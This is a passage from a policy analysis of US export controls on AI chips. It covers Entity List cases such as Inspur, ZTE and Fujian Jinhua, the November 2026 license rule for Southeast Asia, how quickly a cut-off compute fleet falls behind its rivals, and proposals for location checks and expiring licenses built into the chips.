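Inspur Group, which the provincial government of Shandong controls, is one of the world's largest server makers and also sells cloud services to Chinese government bodies. BIS listed the group in March 2023 for acquiring or trying to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernization. At the time, Inspur directly owned shares in about 30 companies, some of which had dozens of units of their own, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

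When BIS listed Inspur Group in March 2023, American suppliers did not know whether they had to stop selling to all of its subsidiaries. In March 2025, BIS listed six of them, five in China and one in Taiwan, for helping to develop supercomputers for the Chinese military. Reuters could not determine whether American companies had kept supplying the subsidiaries in the meantime, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units*. Inspur's main server company, one of the six, did not run out of parts. Its revenue fell by about 5 percent in 2023 and then rose by 74 percent in 2024, to 115 billion yuan (about $16 billion). This growth rules out a crippling effect from the parent's listing, but it does not prove that the listing had no effect, because demand for AI servers was growing everywhere.

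BIS has not listed Aivres, the California company that supplied the Blackwell servers INF Tech used in Indonesia. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation, published in September, which found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips. At the price Indosat paid, roughly $43,000 per chip including the rest of the rack, $3 billion would buy about 69,000 chips, around 30 times as many as INF Tech used.

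The Times reported that Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ultimately used the servers. It based this on thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and contracts, and on visits to sites in three regions. Nvidia said it does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners that help it comply with export rules. Aivres is in California, so selling it chips there is not an export. The servers then went to buyers in Southeast Asia that were not on the list either.

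The Affiliates Rule would probably not have covered Aivres even without the suspension. Pao calls the company Inspur's American subsidiary, but Inspur reportedly owns only a third of Aivres's parent, well below the threshold. The rule also applies only to foreign companies. BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 fits this trade better because it depends on who uses the data center, not on who owns the server maker.

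### The Jinan center and the universities

China's national supercomputing centers are public institutions that provide computing to universities, companies and the state. In 2015, BIS added four institutions behind the Tianhe supercomputers to the Entity List, including the centers in Guangzhou and Tianjin. It added others in 2021, including the center in Jinan.

Procurement notices give some idea of what listed institutions can still buy. A tender is weaker evidence than an award, because it shows only that an institution wants something, not that a supplier has promised to provide it. To confirm delivery, an investigator would need a signed acceptance form, a serial number or a look at the machine.

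The evidence on Jinan is a June 2026 contract award, reported in Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). A Tianjin company won the 148,500-yuan contract (about $22,000) for "one batch" of two Nvidia products: the RTX 5090, a graphics card that can also run AI models, and the DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer. The center did not give quantities or specify whether the cards were the standard RTX 5090, which needs a license for China, or a weaker version that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The DGX Spark is on general sale in China, but selling it to a listed buyer without a license is unlawful. At the RTX 5090's American launch price of about $2,000, the whole budget would have bought around 11 cards, so even if the supplier delivered everything, this was equipment for one research team.

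The evidence on Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which works on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the list since 2001, is stronger. According to Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, its management school bought two H200s in October 2026 from a little-known local company for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). The university published the purchase record, which comes close to documenting a delivery but does not show where the supplier got the chips. The price of about $61,000 each is well above the typical 2025 price outside China of $30,000 to $40,000.

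Renting was cheaper. In January, the university's cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, each worth about 441,000 yuan, for access to servers with eight H200s. If each contract covered one server around the clock, the university paid about 11 yuan ($1.50) per chip per hour, less than most American clouds charged for an H200 in 2025. In April, another institute of the university awarded a contract that specified at least 24 A100s for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations, though this does not prove which chips were used.

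Other institutions buy from the same market. Beihang University, which works on military aviation and space programs, bought four A800s in April for 489,000 yuan, according to Baptista. CNN found that at least six listed Chinese universities reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, two of them within the last few months, as quoted in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

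A supplier in China that provides a restricted chip to a listed university without a license violates US law, but BIS has little power over a small company in Xi'an with no American business. Northwestern Polytechnical's two purchased chips and the 16 in its January contracts total 18, a tiny number for AI development, where the threshold for "significant" compute is roughly 760 H100s. But an engineer simulating airflow over a missile may need only a few dozen chips. A listing can therefore fail to stop weapons research at a university and still make it hard for the university to train a frontier model.

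### Fujian Jinhua

The listing of Fujian Jinhua had a much larger effect. Local and provincial government bodies founded the company in 2016 to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, in a plant costing more than $5 billion. It relied on a Taiwanese partner, United Microelectronics (UMC), to develop the manufacturing process and bought most of its machines from American, Japanese and European companies.

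BIS listed Jinhua in October 2018, when the company was about to begin production, on the grounds that its output would threaten American suppliers of memory chips for military systems. Three days later, US prosecutors announced charges against Jinhua and UMC over the alleged theft of trade secrets from Micron, an American memory maker. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers and UMC suspended its work. By early 2019, Jinhua's preparations for mass production had stopped.

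UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua went to trial, and in February 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted it because prosecutors had not proved their case. The listing remained because it rested on a separate ground, and only the committee could remove it. By then Jinhua had lost more than five years in a fast-moving industry. Because listings take effect quickly and on suspicion, they can do great harm to a company that has committed no crime.

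### Dependence, substitutes and resale

State backing did not save Jinhua. Its owners could cover its losses, as the Russian government did for sanctioned companies, but they could not supply the engineers and spare parts the plant needed. A chip factory relies on its toolmakers for installation, calibration and constant repairs, but a data center can run its installed servers for years without Nvidia's help.

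Jinhua was even more dependent because BIS listed it before its plant was in production. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned in 2026 that a Chinese factory preparing to make advanced chips might have all its tools by the time Washington and its allies agreed to restrict it. A listing would likewise hurt a national cloud company far more if it had land, power and a building but no chips than if it had just finished installing its chips.

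A domestic substitute helped the Guangzhou supercomputing center. Its Tianhe-2 machine, then the fastest in the world, ran on Intel processors, and the 2015 listing blocked an upgrade to newer ones. China's National University of Defense Technology designed its own accelerator chip instead. This raised the machine's speed from 34 to 61 petaflops (61,000 trillion operations per second), but the upgrade came about two years later than planned. Jinhua, by contrast, had no substitute in 2018, because no Chinese toolmaker could equip a whole DRAM line. AI operators fall between these cases. Huawei sells AI chips to Chinese clouds, but the committee, citing American officials, estimated that it could make no more than 200,000 advanced ones in 2025.

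Chips are easier to resell than factory tools. An advanced lithography machine is the size of a bus, and its maker sends engineers to install each one and knows where it is. Two H200s fit in a suitcase and work in an ordinary server. Even custom-made parts can reach a listed company through a front. According to the committee, TSMC made nearly three million AI processor parts for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, believing they were Sophgo's own products, but the parts ended up with Huawei.

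Resale gets harder as orders grow, because a supplier is more likely to notice an order for 50,000 chips than one for 50. The alleged OBON scheme, for example, needed forged leases, a cooperative auditor and thousands of dummy servers. By these tests, a listing would do the most damage to an operator that plans to expand rapidly, has few chips so far and has promised its customers American hardware. Several Gulf and Southeast Asian national champions fit that description much better than China Telecom.

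The same tests apply to American operators if China lists them. Amazon's cloud business buys few dual-use goods directly from China, but its hard drives and cooling fans contain rare earth magnets, most of which China makes. A Chinese ban on sales to Amazon alone would have little effect if drive makers elsewhere could still buy the magnets and sell Amazon finished drives.

### Effects on American suppliers

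The best measurements concern the companies that lose a customer. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. After the announcements, the suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 percent relative to the market, an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier and about $130 billion in total. The suppliers also borrowed less from banks, made less profit and employed fewer people.

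A fall in share prices reflects what investors expect, including further restrictions, so it may overstate the sales lost to any one listing. The study also found that suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that were not under controls, and it found no sign that the suppliers had replaced the lost business at home or in friendly countries. Exporters' caution can therefore spread a listing's effects to companies that BIS never named, which partly makes up for the listing not covering every subsidiary.

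The effect on listed operators is much less certain. Huawei's revenue had nearly returned to its 2020 level by 2024, but nobody can observe how large its cloud business would have become with unrestricted access to TSMC. Too few state-backed clouds have been listed for a comparison like Ahn and Ludema's of sanctioned Russian firms. Even the export bans on Russia as a whole stopped only about half of the trade in the banned goods, and a ban on one company leaves other companies free to buy the same goods and pass them on to it.

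## Cutting off supply

A supply cutoff goes further than placing a company on the Entity List, which still allows BIS to license sales to it. A cutoff halts new chips, spare parts, software or support, for one operator or a whole country. The damage depends on whether the operator needs the halted items every week or can do without them for years.

### What a cutoff can stop

Cutting off a single operator makes sense when the supplier state knows who broke the rule. BIS can do this with a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in any deal involving US-controlled goods and bars others from servicing the goods it already has. A manufacturer can also stop selling on its own, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed, or after a request from BIS, as happened with Company-1, OBON's alleged double. Cutting off the whole country stops the operator from ordering through another local company, but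 it also cuts off operators that have done nothing wrong.

A halt to new chips stops an operator from growing but leaves its installed chips running. A halt to spare parts works slowly, as machines break. The effect of cutting off software depends on where it runs. The basic programs that run Nvidia's chips sit on the operator's own servers and are easy to copy, so a data center that lost its updates would keep working, with more unpatched security holes each month. The supplier can stop programs it hosts the same day. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner that Russia's state-controlled Rosneft partly owns, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. A supplier could shut off AI chips in the same way only if it could remotely withdraw permission to run them.

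### ZTE

ZTE, a phone and telecom equipment maker in Shenzhen, needed a constant supply of American parts. State-owned companies held 51 percent of its largest shareholder, which held about 30 percent of ZTE. The state's stake was too small to meet the ownership test, but China's president later intervened on the company's behalf, which is very strong evidence of state protection.

In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to shipping American equipment to Iran without licenses and misleading investigators. It agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion, and BIS suspended a seven-year export ban on condition that ZTE kept its promises. ZTE told BIS that it had punished the employees involved. It had dismissed four senior people, but it had paid nearly all of the other 35 their full bonuses and sent no reprimands until BIS asked about them. BIS activated the ban on April 15, 2018.

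The year before, ZTE had spent more than $2.3 billion with 211 American suppliers. Its phones used Qualcomm processors and Google's Android software, and its network equipment used American optical parts. On May 9, 24 days after the order, ZTE announced that its main operations had ceased. It had about 75,000 employees and enough cash, but it could not lawfully finish its products. The ban also covered parts and updates for equipment ZTE had already sold, so foreign phone companies that had broken no rule faced trouble maintaining their networks. In July BIS issued a one-month authorization for that maintenance.

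China's president, Xi Jinping, appealed to Donald Trump. On May 13 Trump announced on Twitter that the two of them were working to get ZTE back into business and that too many jobs in China had been lost. The next day he called the matter "reflective of the larger trade deal" he was negotiating. In June the Commerce Department agreed to lift the ban if ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its entire board and senior management, and agreed to pay for a compliance team, chosen by BIS, for ten years. The Senate passed a defense bill that would have restored the ban, but House and Senate negotiators removed the provision. BIS lifted the ban on July 13, three months after imposing it.

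Under these severe terms, a foreign agency replaced the board of ZTE, a Chinese national champion with state shareholders, and placed its own monitors inside the company without an order from a Chinese court or regulator. The 2017 guilty plea had not achieved that, and it is hard to think of a financial sanction that has. ZTE's revenue fell 21 percent in 2018 and it lost about 7 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion), though it was profitable again the next year.

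The quick reversal is discouraging, however. BIS had justified the ban on the narrow ground that ZTE had lied, but the president reopened the case for unrelated reasons. Like the suspended listings, this gives a government reason to wait for the next negotiation. The order stopped ZTE in 24 days because ZTE was a manufacturer and needed a new processor for every phone it sold. A finished data center would have kept running.

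### Licenses for five countries

The November 2026 rule puts pressure on countries by requiring a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement also covers related software and technology, and qualifying shipments already in transit have a 30-day grace period. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

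A license requirement lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) slow or stop a country's supply without writing another rule, though BIS can approve every application. BIS also threatened further steps against countries that "tolerate evasion". It named import restrictions, new license requirements, a lower status in the American export control system, and Entity List entries or temporary export bans for the foreign parties involved.

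Import restrictions could be the heaviest of these. The United States imported more than $50 billion of goods from Malaysia in 2024, most of them unrelated to AI. Losing 1 percent of that trade would cost Malaysian exporters about $500 million in sales. Even a modest chance of that loss is significant for a host deciding whether to discipline a cloud company that earns $10 million from a barred customer.

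BIS has not said how it will distinguish a government that tolerates evasion from one that cannot detect it. This distinction matters in Malaysia. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on December 1 that his officials were struggling to enforce the American rules because they had no proper records of who buys the chips. He asked Washington for the importers' names. Malaysia has required permits for exporting such chips since July 2025, but smugglers do not apply for them. Nvidia and the server makers know the buyers' names, and American officials can demand them. If the United States refuses the request, it will be in a weak position to criticize Malaysia for failing to catch evasion.

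There is also some doubt about how firmly the U.S. government supports the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Agencies rarely announce that someone else wrote their regulations. A host government could reasonably wonder how strictly BIS will apply this one, or whether it would survive if different advisers gained influence with the president.

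### Nvidia stops delivering

Within ten days of the announcement, deliveries stopped for many buyers anyway. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Super Micro then told buyers there that Nvidia would not release their orders. The report's sources did not know whether the halt would end once the companies had worked out how to comply. In early December, Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026) also reported an instruction to halt shipments immediately, but its headline described the freeze as global rather than limited to the four countries.

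The rule did not require Nvidia to do this, but the company had good reason to be careful. A supplier that ships to the wrong customer risks a penalty of twice the value of the sale, while one that ships late mostly risks annoying a customer who has few other places to buy. Nvidia also faced scrutiny in Congress that month related to an investigation. A supplier's caution has the same effect as an export ban on an operator waiting for servers.

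The mere possibility of new controls was enough to hold up financing. On November 13, three days before the rule came out, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported that, according to bankers, about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled.

Malaysia had a lot at stake because data centers and cloud services made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). A property consultant in Johor, the state with the most data centers, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left, and that projects depending on Chinese customers might struggle to raise funds. A former manager of a Malaysian project was more pessimistic, saying that up to half of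 the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. The same source said that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, with half the capacity meant for Chinese clients, so some of the projects now at risk may have been speculative from the start.

The cutoff applies to operators whether or not they are suspected of wrongdoing. A company that ordered 500 chips for local hospitals received the same answer as one planning to pass them to Shanghai. American clouds are exempt from the license requirement, so a Malaysian bank that cannot get capacity from a local company may rent it from Google, which has a $15 billion project in the country. It is unclear from the Financial Times account whether Nvidia's halt also applied to American buyers. National champions in Southeast Asia could lose customers because of other companies' violations, and their governments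 will notice that American firms gained those customers.

### What the host governments did

The pressure produced action quickly, mostly in the direction Washington wanted. Malaysia's trade ministry said it would notify 117 approved data-center projects of the American requirements once Washington had officially communicated them (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). A day later, a deputy minister announced a review of chip shipments for illegal re-export, with help from customs and other enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

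When BIS listed Megaspeed and six related companies, the ministry had Malaysia's investment authority tell data centers not to host them, lease them space or provide them services, according to Mustaffa. That went beyond the American listing, which does not stop a landlord from renting a server hall to a listed company. It is one of the few clear cases of a host government acting against named companies over compute, but Megaspeed is based in Singapore and had no protector in the Malaysian government.

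Singapore's ministries said they were talking with American officials about how to arrange "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). That would presumably mean easier licenses for companies that both countries trust.

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, objected to limits on non-American investors when he met Trump at a summit in Manila. The Straits Times reported that he was prepared to accept a condition that American firms send chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. BIS's summary of the rule concerns chips going into Malaysia and contains no such condition, so the two governments may be negotiating about more than one thing or misunderstanding each other. Anwar said he accepted the American terms because "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its chip and electronics industries.

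### How fast a fleet falls behind

A cloud operator that can buy no more chips declines in two ways. Its chips fail, and its rivals keep buying. If a share *f* of its chips fails each year and leading rivals multiply their compute by *g* each year, then after *t* years its standing relative to them, as a fraction of what it was at the cutoff, is:

((1 − *f*) / *g*)<sup>*t*</sup>

Suppose that each year 9 percent of a cut-off operator's chips fail and its rivals triple their compute. After two years the operator has 0.91², or 83 percent, of its chips, and its rivals have nine times the compute they had. Its compute relative to theirs is then 83 percent ÷ 9, or about 9 percent of what it was.

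Data from Meta give the failure rate some support. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from failures in the chips' memory during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. If each interruption involved a different chip, 1.3 percent of the chips failed in that time, or about 9 percent a year. Some of them probably worked again after a reset or repair, so the permanent loss may be well below that.

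For growth, the research group Epoch AI has published two useful rates. Its 2025 study of AI supercomputers found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. It later estimated that the world's total stock of AI computing power was growing by about 3.3 times a year. With a 9 percent failure rate, these give:

| Years after cutoff | Chips still working | Relative standing, rivals growing 2.5× a year | Relative standing, rivals growing 3.3× a year |
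|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| 2 | 83% | 13% | 8% |
| 3 | 75% | 5% | 2% |

Almost all of the decline comes from the rivals' growth. Even if no chips failed, the operator would still be down to between 9 and 16 percent after two years. So once a supplier state has cut off new chips, cutting off spare parts as well does little more to keep the operator away from the frontier.

Repairs matter more than they appear to in the table if the operator also loses its engineers. With 83 percent of chips working and the failures scattered at random, only about 22 percent of eight-chip servers would still be complete. A competent technician can restore most of the incomplete servers by moving working chips between them, but an operator that had always relied on the manufacturer's staff might not be able to do this.

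The table also leaves out a factor in the operator's favor, which is that developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace held and the operator could learn the new methods, the same training would need an eighth of the compute after two years. With 83 percent of its original chips, the operator could then do work that would have taken 6.6 times the original fleet using the old methods. It would keep getting more capable, though it would fall far behind its rivals.

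Whether a cutoff works therefore depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. A national cloud that sells computing to AI developers would lose customers to competitors with faster machines and might give in within a year or two. A defense ministry with 4,000 H100s would still have about 3,300 after two years. It could use 2,000 of them for a month to train a targeting model, and that model would be better than the one it could have trained at the start.

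### Stockpiles and smuggled spares

An operator that expects a cutoff can stockpile supplies. Huawei's inventories rose by 73 percent in 2019, the year BIS listed it, to about 167 billion yuan ($24 billion). The stockpile sustained the company through 2020, but its revenue fell sharply in 2021. BIS left operators little time to stockpile in November 2026, when the rule took effect three days after it became public.

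Stockpiling replacement chips is much cheaper than stockpiling enough to keep growing. An operator with 10,000 H100s that loses 9 percent of them a year needs about 2,700 replacements to stay at full strength for three years, which would cost $68 million at $25,000 each. To match rivals growing 2.5 times a year, it would need another 52,500 chips within two years, costing about $1.3 billion. Stored chips also bring in no revenue while newer models overtake them, so an operator that had 52,500 extra chips would use them instead of storing them.

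Smuggling has a similar limit. The Chinese university that bought two H200s in October paid about $61,000 for each, well above the usual price. At that price, 900 replacement chips a year would cost about $55 million, which a state could easily afford for an operator it cared about. Smuggling tens of thousands would be harder to hide, though not impossible. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Even the median, which covers every buyer in China, is less than some individual companies bought legally that year.

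Tang and Tran (2026) warn in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that if renting chips abroad becomes harder while older chips remain obtainable, companies may go back to acquiring hardware, including by smuggling. The November rule restricts renting in the region where the best-documented smuggling allegations arose.

### Chinese chips

China is the only country now under American chip restrictions that can replace Nvidia's products at any scale, and so far it can do so only in part. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At the growth rates above, that corresponds to a lag of roughly two to three years. China has plenty of electricity, but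 Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less computing per unit of power.

Chinese chips have made more progress at running finished models than at training new ones. In December 2026, TechNode reported DeepSeek's statement that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. In 2025, according to the Financial Times, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's. But China Telecom said in 2024 that it had trained a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, entirely on domestic chips.

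Beijing pushed its operators toward domestic chips while foreign chips were still on sale. In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had told data centers built with state money to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. According to Tang and Tran, Beijing later approved some imports only if the buyer also bought domestic chips, reportedly in a 70:30 ratio. An American cutoff therefore now has the least effect on the operators most clearly owned by the Chinese state.

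The risk of pushing China to do without American chips is a weak reason to keep selling them. Tang and Tran argue that each new condition on the chips gives Beijing another reason to replace them, and so shortens the time in which Washington has any influence. The argument has some merit, and ZTE's near-collapse certainly alarmed Chinese officials. But by Tang and Tran's own account, allowing H200 sales in January 2026 did not appear to change China's plans. Researchers they cite thought those sales could have reached nearly a million chips, more than twice the comparable number that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. If China will build its own industry either way, selling the chips mostly gives its developers more computing power in the meantime.

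Other hosts might buy Chinese chips too. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a national AI project would use 3,000 Huawei chips, then withdrew the statement the next day. BIS had warned the week before that using Huawei's most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American export rules. Huawei also had few chips to export because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make. An operator in Thailand or Indonesia that loses access to Nvidia chips will probably wait several years for a comparable supply from China.

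### Retaliation

A host can also retaliate against the supplier state for the cutoff. China is best able to do this, because it refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and hard drives. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring export licenses for seven of them and for magnets containing them. Its magnet exports in May were 74 percent lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week because it lacked magnets.

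The United States responded in late May, when BIS told Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which dominate the market for chip-design software, to stop selling it to China without a license. BIS withdrew the order in early July after the two governments reached a deal on rare earths. Later that month the administration agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip, which BIS had effectively stopped in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the agreement on magnets. The halt to H20 sales had lasted about three months, like the ZTE ban.

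Retaliation also puts pressure on the allies whose help a complete cutoff requires. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in Guangdong, carmakers on several continents began to run short, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. Machines from the Dutch company ASML are essential for making advanced AI chips, so Washington has to take Dutch fears of retaliation seriously.

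Malaysia also has leverage, since it does about 13 percent of the world's chip assembly, testing and packaging. But many of the factories that do this work belong to American companies and employ Malaysians, and stopping their exports would damage the industry that Anwar says he is trying to build. Thailand and Indonesia have even less leverage. Cutoffs are therefore likely to last longest against countries that cannot retaliate, and in November 2026 most of those countries were already offering to cooperate.

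An American operator would be harder to cut off than any of them. Amazon and Microsoft depend on foreign suppliers as much as ZTE did. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, and South Korean companies make most of the specialized memory used with them. If Amazon broke an international compute rule and Washington refused to act, Taiwan and South Korea could stop its growth by blocking those exports, and the same arithmetic would apply to its existing chips. But both governments rely on the United States for their defense, and they seem very unlikely to risk that over a training run.

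## Controls built into the chips

Financial sanctions, listings and supply cutoffs all leave installed chips running, and normally only the host state can order them switched off. A control built into the chips might stop them remotely. The two main proposals are location checks and expiring licenses. A location check shows an outside party roughly where a chip is. An expiring license makes the chip stop or slow down unless an outside party keeps renewing it. Of the two, only an expiring license could stop or slow the chips when the host state refuses to act, and no AI chip on the market is known to have one for this purpose.

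### Finding a chip

GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data center and easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The leading alternative measures time. A server at a known place sends the chip a question, the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so:

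greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 300 km per millisecond ÷ 2

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore receives the chip's reply in 5 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 750 kilometers from Singapore. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 kilometers away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A reply after 40 milliseconds proves very little, because the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometers away or nearby on a slow network.

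Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always enough to tell Singapore from Johor, which lies across a narrow strait and has most of Malaysia's data centers.

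Researchers agree that the method is feasible but differ on how cost-effective it is. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any of them. CSET still wants inspections to follow up on leads, and it wants an independent body to run the servers so that nobody with a stake in the results controls them.

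A location check would probably have exposed the scheme prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, because replica servers cannot produce a chip's signature. It would have found nothing wrong at Indosat, whose chips stayed in Indonesia while INF Tech used them remotely. State-backed operators are more often in Indosat's position, because a national cloud can serve a barred customer or train a model for its own army without moving any chips.

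If 2,000 of a state cloud's 10,000 chips stopped responding, they might be in another country, in a storeroom or in a military annex that the defense ministry keeps offline for ordinary security reasons. Finding out would require an inspection. The main American bill on the subject provides for on-site audits of offline data centers, according to CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that campaigns for the bill. The host government can refuse an audit, just as it can refuse an end-use check today. Losing contact with the chips would give the supplier state a reason to hold back the next shipment, but it would not disable them.

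### How an expiring license would work

An expiring license uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The process would go like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and permanently stores the issuer's public key in it.
2. The issuer, which could be the chip company, BIS or an international body, signs a license that names the chip and an end date.
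3. The chip checks the signature and the date, then runs at full speed.
4. Before the end date the operator asks for a new license, and the issuer signs one if it is satisfied with the operator's conduct.
5. If the issuer declines, the chip keeps working until the end date. Then it stops or slows down.

The issuer shuts down a chip by withholding the signature on a new license, not by sending a command, so the scheme works even if the chip is offline. An operator could carry new licenses into an isolated site on a memory stick.

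*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes several controls built into chips. In one, set out by the research organization RAND, a chip slows to 1 percent of its normal performance when its license expires. At that speed, 2,000 H100s would do the work of 20, and a month-long training run would take more than eight years. Another control limits the amount of computation instead of the number of days, and the chip needs a new allowance when it has used up the old one.

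Remote locking has a precedent in farm machinery. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken equipment worth about $5 million from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya. The dealer tracked the machines by GPS and locked them remotely so they would not start. The dealer's contact said the thieves had since found consultants who were trying to bypass the lock.

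The issuer also needs to know that the operator has broken a rule, and the chip can provide only some of the evidence. Nvidia's H100 can already prove some facts about its software to an outsider, but Ansari notes that this works for single chips, while a large training run uses hundreds or thousands. Evidence about customers and their purposes would still have to come from outside the chip.

### How long the operator can keep going

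An issuer's refusal to renew a license takes effect when the current license expires, so the delay depends on the license's length. If licenses last *T* days and start at random times, the time left on a chip's license on the day of the refusal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *T* days. The average is *T*/2, or 45 days for a 90-day license.

A lot can happen in 45 days. At 40 percent of top speed, 2,000 H100s could do the following amounts of computing in the average time left:

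| License length | Average time left | Operations | Compared with training DeepSeek's V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 2 × 10²³ | 8% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 1 × 10²⁴ | about a third |
| 90 days | 45 days | 3 × 10²⁴ | about the same |
| 365 days | 183 days | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | about four times |

An operator that plans its breach can get more computing than the average. If all its licenses expire on the same day, it can start the prohibited run just after a renewal and have the full 90 days. Staggering the expiry dates prevents this. The 2,000 chips would then drop out at about 22 a day, and the total computing left would be the same as in the average case.

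Shorter licenses are riskier for honest operators, because a technical failure or a budget dispute at the issuer could stop their chips. If operators renew only at the last moment, a three-day outage at the issuer would stop about 3 percent of chips on 90-day licenses and 43 percent of chips on 7-day licenses. Renewing early solves this but gives a rule-breaker more time before its chips stop. If everyone renews 90-day licenses at the halfway point, every chip has at least 45 days left, and the average rises to 67.5 days.

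Delays in detecting a breach and deciding how to respond are likely to matter more than the wait for a license to expire. BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Waiting for a 90-day license to expire would have added less than a tenth to that, on average. The decision to refuse renewal would also be open to the same bargaining as other penalties. The ban on ZTE lasted 89 days. If BIS had refused to renew 90-day licenses for the same period, the average chip would have been off for only the last 44 days.

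### When the state has the chip

The operator possesses the chip, so a control built into it has to keep working even if the operator wants it to fail. Budget, engineering skill and fear of prosecution would limit a private company that tried to defeat the control. A state-backed operator can call on national laboratories, take its time and rely on its government for legal protection. These advantages weaken confidence in any on-chip control, however well designed.

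Ansari separates commercial evaders from states. The security features in today's AI chips are designed to protect cloud customers from one another, not to protect the chip from its owner. Ansari thinks even a state would find it impractical to deal with thousands of chips one by one. But a weakness shared by every chip of one design would be much worse, because the state would have to find it only once.

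Ansari proposes that tampering with a chip should leave traces an inspector can find later, as it does with seals at nuclear sites. This is a more modest goal than a tamper-proof chip, and a sensible one for a country that admits inspectors. But a host country that shields its operator will not let inspectors in to find the traces.

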